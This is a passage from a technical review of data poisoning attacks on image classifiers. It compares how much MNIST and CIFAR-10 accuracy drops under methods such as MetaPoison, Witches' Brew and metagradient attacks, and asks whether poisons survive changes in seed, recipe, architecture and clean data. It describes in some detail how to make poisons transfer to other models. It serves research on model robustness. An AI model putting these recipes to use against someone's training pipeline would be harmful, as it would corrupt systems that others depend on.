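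The full MNIST results suggest that weak optimization is a large part of the problem. Apart from simple label flipping, every attack in the main comparison lowered logistic regression's accuracy by 2.5 to 2.8 points. Such different methods would probably not give such similar results if the search method were limiting them. On the convolutional network, the same attacks did anything from raising accuracy by 0.42 points to lowering it by 1.11. The back-gradient attack did at most a tenth of the possible damage to that network, and at most about a quarter of the possible damage to the three-layer network.

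Lu and colleagues also tested a third method, pGAN, a 2019 attack that uses a generative adversarial network and keeps its poisons similar to clean images. It lowered accuracy by 1.09 points for the three-layer network and 0.74 for the convolutional one. So the much larger drops don't depend on total gradient descent ascent alone.

Better attacks also narrowed the gap between convex models and networks. Logistic regression lost more than 20 times as many accuracy points as the convolutional network under the back-gradient attack, but only 2.5 times as many under total gradient descent ascent. The comparison is imperfect because the attacks place different limits on labels and pixels, but most of the network's apparent robustness disappeared under the stronger attack.

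The 2025 result is stronger evidence for the same point. Against the same network and with the same number of poisons, gradient canceling lowered accuracy by less than a point and metagradient descent lowered it by 14.4 points. Anyone who had tested only gradient canceling would have concluded that this network was almost immune. Engstrom and colleagues don't report an attack with fixed labels, so the optimized labels may account for some of the difference, but choosing labels well is also part of the optimization.

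Networks do resist some poisoning, however. Adding mislabelled images equal to 3% of the training set lowered the ResNet-18's accuracy by only 0.16 points, so an attacker needs to choose the poisons carefully. In another experiment, Lu and colleagues used the simpler, merged objective to perturb a growing share of the CIFAR-10 training images. The ResNet-18 still reached 91.85% accuracy with 60% of the images perturbed and 85.77% with 80%. Its accuracy fell to 16.65% only when every image was perturbed.

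The network's resistance to poisoning depends on the attack. Perturbing 60% of the data lowered accuracy by 3.1 points, whereas total gradient descent ascent, which used the correct objective, lowered it by 5.54 points with only 2.9% poisoned. The clean data protected the network less well against poisons designed to change what it does on clean images than against poisons designed for the wrong goal.

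The damage also depends on the dataset. Logistic regression on MNIST lost only about 3 points of accuracy under the best of these attacks, while Koh and colleagues raised the error of a linear spam filter by more than 20 points with the same nominal budget. The small drops for networks on MNIST may partly reflect how easy the digits are to classify. Lu and colleagues also found MNIST harder to poison than CIFAR-10. The metagradient attack was tested only on CIFAR-10, so the 1.11-point drop for the convolutional network on MNIST could be close to the largest possible drop or far below it.

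## Do poisons survive a new training run?

An attacker computes a poison on surrogate models, but the damage has to happen in a model that somebody else trains. The attacker's run and the victim's can differ in four ways:

- The seed: the victim starts from other random weights and goes through the data in another order.
- The training recipe: the victim may use another learning rate, batch size, type of augmentation or number of epochs.
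- The architecture: the victim may train another kind of network.
- The clean data: the victim's remaining images may not be the ones the attacker had.

A poison transfers if its effect survives such a change. Every attacker faces the first change, since even a victim who copies the attacker's code will normally draw new random numbers. The main results of the previous section already include this change, because Lu and colleagues measured the damage on models trained from scratch, as did Engstrom and colleagues. Evidence on the other three changes is patchier.

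On a strongly convex loss, every seed leads to the same weights, but the training recipe still affects how well a poison works. For instance, Koh and colleagues' influence attack on a spam filter lost much of its effect when the victim used a weaker weight penalty than the attacker had assumed.

### How a poison overfits

In the two-weight example, the model trains on the input (1, x) with label 2, and the attacker wants to raise w1. If the attacker's surrogate starts at (3, 0), following its exact gradient from x = 1 to x = 3 raises the surrogate's final w1 from 2.5 to 2.9. But if the victim's model starts at (0, 0), the same poison backfires and lowers its final w1 from 1 to 0.2.

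This is overfitting, with training runs in place of training examples. A poison overfits when it exploits accidents of one run, just as a model does when it learns accidents of its training set. An attacker who can adjust 3,072,000 pixel values has many ways to fit those accidents.

The remedy is to maximize the average damage over all the runs that the victim might carry out:

choose D_p to maximize the average of J(w_r) over runs r,

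where w_r stands for the weights that run r produces from the clean data and D_p. In the two-weight example, if both starting weights come from a normal distribution with mean 0, the average of w1 over seeds is 2/(1 + x²). The attacker should therefore move x to 0. Every victim then ends with w1 = 2, whatever the starting point. That is less than the 2.9 the attacker could get from one favourable seed, but it doesn't depend on luck.

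If the average is smooth, its gradient is the average of the gradients of single runs. We can split each run's gradient into a part that all runs share and a part specific to that run. Suppose the specific part is five times as long as the shared part and points in an unrelated direction in each run. The gradient from one run then has a cosine of only 0.2 with the shared part, where 1 means they point the same way and 0 means they are perpendicular. Averaging over 24 runs shrinks the specific part to about the length of the shared part and raises the cosine to 0.7.

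The attacker can get much the same benefit by using a different run for each step. Over 60 steps on one fixed run, the run-specific part of the gradient accumulates as fast as the shared part and remains five times as large. With a new run at each step, the run-specific parts partly cancel, and their total is only about 0.65 times the shared total. These figures only illustrate the principle, because they assume that the gradients stay the same while the poison moves, when in fact the gradients will change.

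### Indiscriminate poisons on other models

The 2017 paper on the back-gradient attack included systematic transfer tests, in which the attacker knew the training data but not the victim's type of model. On the spam and ransomware data, with up to 20 poisons and 100 clean examples, poisons computed for one linear model did about as much harm to another. They did less, but still noticeable, harm to a small network with ten hidden units. Poisons computed for that network harmed the linear models much less.

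On MNIST, poisons did not transfer between logistic regression and the convolutional network in either direction. The ten poisons that had roughly doubled logistic regression's error had no effect on the network. Poisons computed for the network barely harmed logistic regression, doing about as much damage as random label flips.

We can't learn much about transfer from the second failure, because those poisons hadn't significantly harmed even the network they were meant for. The first failure is more informative, but it is based on only ten poisons and five splits of the data.

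The later attack by Lu and colleagues did damage networks, so it allows a better test. They computed poisons on each of their three MNIST models and used them against all three, with a budget of 3% of the clean data. The table shows the accuracy drop in percentage points.

| Poison computed on | Victim: logistic regression | Victim: three-layer network | Victim: convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
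| Logistic regression | 2.79 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| Three-layer network | 0.13 | 1.50 | 0.62 |
| Convolutional network | 3.22 | 1.47 | 1.11 |

Poisons made for the convolutional network harmed the three-layer network nearly as much as poisons made for that network, and they harmed logistic regression more than poisons made for logistic regression did. The direct attack on logistic regression therefore failed to find a more harmful poison within the same budget, even though training logistic regression is a convex problem.

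Poisons from the other two models mostly did not transfer. The three-layer network's poisons lowered the convolutional network's accuracy by 0.62 points, a little over half the drop caused by the convolutional network's own poisons, but they barely affected logistic regression. The smallest entries in the table correspond to 12 or 13 of the 10,000 test images, and Lu and colleagues don't state how many runs they are based on, so they may be noise.

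The two studies' results conflict on the direction in which poisons transfer better. In 2017, poisons transferred more easily from linear models to a small network than in the other direction, but in 2022 the convolutional network was the best source of transferable poisons. The 2017 explanation for the failure on MNIST was that the network's poisons had changed too little to affect logistic regression. That can't be a general rule, because the convolutional network's poisons in 2022 also looked very much like clean digits and had correct labels, yet they lowered logistic regression's accuracy by 3.22 points.

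Lu and colleagues don't explain the pattern. One guess is that a poison has to corrupt something fairly general about the digits to work on the convolutional network, while logistic regression can be harmed by distortions that a network learns to ignore. Three models and one dataset aren't enough to confirm this. Still, an attacker who doesn't know the victim's model shouldn't automatically pick the surrogate that is easiest to attack.

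### Two training steps on 24 models

Targeted attacks provide the most detailed evidence on how poisons overfit, but we can't infer anything about overall accuracy from a 70% success rate at mislabelling one image.

Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020), in *MetaPoison*, found that poisons computed on a single surrogate overfit that network's weights at one particular epoch and failed to steer newly initialized networks. Their method therefore uses many surrogates at once:

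1. Train 24 networks from different random starts and stop them at staggered points, the first after one epoch and the last after 24.
2. Copy each network and train the copy for two steps on data that include the current poisons. Measure how far the copy is from giving the target image the wrong label.
3. Average this loss over the 24 copies, differentiate it through the two steps, and adjust all the poisoned images together.
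4. Discard the copies. Train each original network for one more epoch on the original data, and restart any network that has reached the end of its schedule from new random weights.

The attacker repeats the last three stages 60 times. For 500 poisoned CIFAR-10 images, this takes about six hours on one graphics processor. The staggering matters because the victim model trains on the poisons in every epoch, so they should push its weights toward the attacker's goal early in training as well as late.

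Since the attacker discards the copies, earlier versions of the poison never affect the surrogates' weights. This avoids the problem Vicol and colleagues found with warm starts, where weights stored old data. However, the attacker never observes how the small pushes add up over a whole training run.

In a test with poisoned frogs and a target airplane, the average surrogate loss after two training steps improved for about 25 updates of the poison, then levelled off before the copies would have mislabelled the airplane. But when Huang and colleagues trained 20 victims from scratch on each of several saved versions of the poison, the attack kept getting more effective for up to 200 updates. A victim takes about 80,000 training steps, and a push too weak to matter in two steps can have a large effect over the whole run. The surrogate loss was therefore a poor guide to when to stop updating the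 poison.

### How often the targeted attack works

In their main experiments, Huang and colleagues altered 500 of the 50,000 training images (1%) to make the victim model misclassify one particular image. For example, they altered pictures of dogs so that the model would classify a particular bird as a dog. They repeated this for ten birds, training six victim models with different random seeds for each. With ResNet-20, the attack succeeded in 72% of these 60 runs. Across all the architectures and both pairs of classes they tried, success rates ranged from 40% to 90%.

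Feature collision, an older method tested for comparison, succeeded in none of the runs. It alters training images until a fixed network represents them almost exactly as it represents the target. The victim network here learns its features from scratch, so it doesn't share the representation that the attacker matched.

The 60 runs are not 60 independent tests. Success varied greatly from one target image to another, and each figure covers only ten targets.

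Even with the target held fixed, the victim's seed made a large difference. For one bird, Huang and colleagues computed six sets of 500 poisons from different seeds of the attack and trained 300 victims on each set. The six sets performed almost identically, so the attack's seed hardly mattered. But within each set, only roughly half of the victims classified the bird as a dog. The success of an attack on a single image is therefore best described as a probability over training runs, and a demonstration on one victim is weak evidence of how well the attack works.

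The attack succeeded more consistently with a larger poison budget. Huang and colleagues trained 72 ResNet-20 networks at each of three poison levels. Without poison, the networks classified the target image correctly as a bird. With 0.5% poison, some classified it as a dog and others did not. With 5%, nearly all classified it as a dog by the end of training.

Huang and colleagues also varied parts of the method, with mixed results:

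- With one surrogate instead of 24, the poisons were ineffective. Success rose with the number of surrogates and levelled off at around 24.
- Without new random starts, success was 51%, compared with 60% for the full method, over 100 victim runs.
- Unrolling one step produced worse poisons than unrolling two. Anything from two to nine steps worked about equally well, and twelve did slightly better.

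The first result is the clearest. Huang and colleagues call the second "modest but significant", which seems too confident. If each figure comes from 100 independent runs, the nine-point difference has a standard error of about seven points, so chance could explain it. The comparison was also a weak test of new starts, because the version without them still had 24 surrogates, each presumably with its own initial weights. If one network restarts after each update, the full method raises the number of different starts from 24 to about 84, which should help much less than going from one to 24.

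The third result supports short unrolling only within a narrow range. Twelve steps are a tiny part of a run of 80,000, so the test doesn't show whether a gradient through the whole run would have produced better or worse poisons. Huang and colleagues argue that an exact gradient for one arbitrary seed encourages overfitting, and that a short horizon counteracts this. But an attacker can also counteract the overfitting by changing the seed.

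Engstrom and colleagues trained a single new surrogate in each round, and their attack worked. This contradicts MetaPoison less than it seems to, because a surrogate in MetaPoison advances by only one epoch between poison updates. An attacker with one surrogate would therefore see nearly the same weights many times in a row, and only one stage of training at a time. Training a new surrogate in every round and differentiating through the whole run avoids both problems.

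Some of this evidence may apply to indiscriminate attacks better than the success rates do. The loss on a single image varies much more between runs than accuracy on thousands of images does, so an indiscriminate attacker might need to average over fewer seeds. For instance, the accuracy drops that Lu and colleagues measured on their MNIST networks barely varied between runs.

Poisons face another difficulty besides survival. When Huang and colleagues adapted their method to lower overall accuracy, the error rose by only a few percentage points. They suggest that a loss averaged over many images constrains the poison more than a loss on a single image.

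### Other recipes and architectures

Huang and colleagues computed one collection of poisons with a fixed recipe, then trained victims with other learning rates, batch sizes and forms of regularization. They trained 30 victims for each of ten target birds, or 300 per setting, again with 1% poison. Large changes to the learning rate or batch size reduced success only somewhat, as did augmentation, which randomly crops and flips the images. The modest effect of augmentation surprised them, because cropping and flipping change an image much more than the poison does.

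Poisons transferred unevenly between architectures. Those computed on ResNet-20 worked in more than 70% of runs on two quite different networks, while those computed on VGG13 did much worse on ResNet-20. Huang and colleagues suggest that batch normalization, which their VGG13 lacked, may keep poisons from overfitting to the surrogate. The choice of surrogate mattered a lot, as it did in the MNIST results of Lu and colleagues, and we can't use how well poisons transfer from one network to another to predict how well they transfer in the other direction.

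Their hardest test used Google Cloud AutoML, a commercial service that trains an image classifier on uploaded data and hides both the architecture and the training recipe. With 0.5% poison computed on ResNet-20, the attack succeeded in more than 15% of runs. The sample was only 20 models, two for each bird, so that is a handful of successes. The test does show that a targeted poison can survive a change of seed, recipe and architecture together, though it succeeds much less often than under familiar conditions.

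Other targeted attacks have proved less robust. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild et al., 2021) benchmarked attacks on networks trained from scratch and on fine-tuned ones. According to a summary by Goldblum and colleagues, feature collision methods were brittle when the attacker didn't know the victim's architecture and training settings.

The ranking of attacks also depended on the dataset. *Witches' Brew* did best against networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has larger images, it did worse than Bullseye Polytope, a method that surrounds the target with poisons in the network's feature space. A ranking on CIFAR-10 is therefore weak evidence of how attacks rank on other datasets.

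### Matching gradients and nearby minima

*Witches' Brew* makes transfer easier to aim for by simplifying the calculation. As Lu and colleagues describe it, the attacker trains a surrogate on clean data and then leaves its weights alone. Let g_a be the gradient of the attacker's loss at those weights, which is low when the target gets the wrong label, and let g_p be the training gradient that the poisoned images produce. An ordinary training step moves the weights by −ηg_p, where η is the learning rate. To first order, this changes the attacker's loss by

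−η (g_a · g_p).

If the gradients of the training loss and the attacker's loss point the same way, a victim who lowers the training loss unknowingly lowers the attacker's loss too. The attacker adjusts the poisoned pixels to bring the gradients into closer alignment. This requires no inverse Hessian or stored training history.

The alignment can still be specific to one set of weights, but averaging it over several surrogates takes little compute. Suppose poison A has a cosine of 0.9 with the attacker's gradient on the first surrogate and −0.1 on the second, while poison B has 0.5 on both. An attacker with only the first surrogate would choose A, but one who averages over both would choose B, which has the higher average (0.5 versus 0.4) and pushes both networks in the intended direction.

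To first order, matching gradients amounts to looking one training step ahead. Huang and colleagues had found that looking one step ahead worked less well than looking two, yet Goldblum and colleagues describe *Witches' Brew* as an improvement on MetaPoison. The methods differ in other ways too, but the number of unrolled steps evidently doesn't determine how well a poison works. *Witches' Brew* also succeeded against Google's AutoML service with ImageNet data. All of these successes were in targeted attacks. In 2022, Lu and colleagues considered gradient matching unstudied for indiscriminate attacks and suggested it as future work.

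Sharpness-aware poisoning (SAPA) replaces the average over runs with a worst case near one solution. The attacker looks for a poison that works across nearby minima, so that a slightly different result of training won't cancel its effect. For an attacker who wants a high validation loss, the idea is to maximize the lowest value of J within a distance ρ of the surrogate's weights w. To first order, that value is

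J(w) − ρ‖∇J(w)‖,

where ∇J(w) is the gradient of J with respect to the weights. With ρ = 0.1, a poison that gives a loss of 3 with a gradient of length 20 scores 1, while a poison that gives a loss of 2.5 with a gradient of length 5 scores 2. The second is less damaging on the surrogate but less fragile.

This protects against small differences in the weights. But two seeds can lead to solutions that are far apart, and a poison that works throughout a small ball around one solution may still fail at another. Sampling new seeds tests the poison against such differences directly, but requires more training.

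### From smoothed to ordinary training

Transfer is a bigger concern for the metagradient attack because it depends on smoothed training, which a real attacker can't ask the victim to use.

Engstrom and colleagues measured each round's test accuracy on a new model, trained from new random weights with a new data order, before computing the next metagradient. The drop to 78% therefore can't come from fitting the poison to a single run.

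They also inserted the finished poisons into the training data of a standard, non-smoothed version of the network. Its accuracy fell by 10.2 points, from 92.8% to 82.6%, which is about 70% of the 14.4 points the smoothed network lost. The drop is nearly twice the 5.54 points that a ResNet-18 lost to Lu and colleagues' attack with a 3% budget, although the two experiments differ in many other ways.

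This answers one objection to the attack. An exact gradient through ordinary training may be useless, but the attacker can compute a poison where the landscape is smooth and use it where it isn't. A gradient on the ordinary network would have been a poor guide to a large change in the poison, but that change still did great damage to the network.

The result doesn't show why 4.2 points of the drop disappeared. Ordinary training may be harder to damage, or the poison may be partly fitted to the smoothed recipe. A direct attack on the ordinary network would help distinguish these explanations, but metagradients don't work well there. Engstrom and colleagues also don't state how many runs the 82.6% is based on. With 10,000 test images, the sampling error in a single measurement is about 0.4 points, which is too small to explain the damage, but the variation between seeds is unknown.

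The test was also narrow. Both networks were versions of ResNet-9, with small differences in architecture as well as recipe. The standard version differed from the smoothed one in its pooling layers, the position of its batch normalization and the scale of its outputs. Engstrom and colleagues didn't report results for a different family of networks, or for a victim who trains for 100 or 200 epochs, as the victims of the earlier attacks did. They also didn't test a victim who replaces each set of label probabilities with the single most likely class, which would erase part of the optimized poison before training began.

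### When the clean data change

In the indiscriminate attacks above, and in MetaPoison, the victim trained on the same clean images the attacker had used, so these experiments did not test the fourth kind of change. There is good reason to expect it to matter, because a poison is most powerful where the clean data leave the model unconstrained, and another sample of clean data may leave it unconstrained in different places.

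A ridge regression with one weight per feature shows how much a change in the clean data can weaken poisons. Suppose a feature appears in none of the attacker's clean training examples, and ten poisons have the value 1 for this feature and the label 1. With a penalty of half the squared weight, training gives the feature a weight of 10/11, or about 0.91. If the victim's clean data contain 100 examples with the same feature value and the label 0, the weight is 10/111, or about 0.09, so the same poisons lose about nine-tenths of their effect.

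The attacker can reduce this risk, like the others, by computing poisons on several samples of clean data and averaging. If the attack already trains a new model each round, changing the clean sample each time would add no training runs, but the attacker would need enough data to draw from.

In a related experiment, Huang and colleagues computed 5,000 poisoned dog images together and gave the victims a random 500 of them. These worked better than 500 computed as a set from the same original pictures. This suggests that a targeted attack can succeed even if most of the poisons never reach the victim's dataset. It is less clear whether an indiscriminate attack can, since lowering accuracy across all classes may require the poisons to work together.
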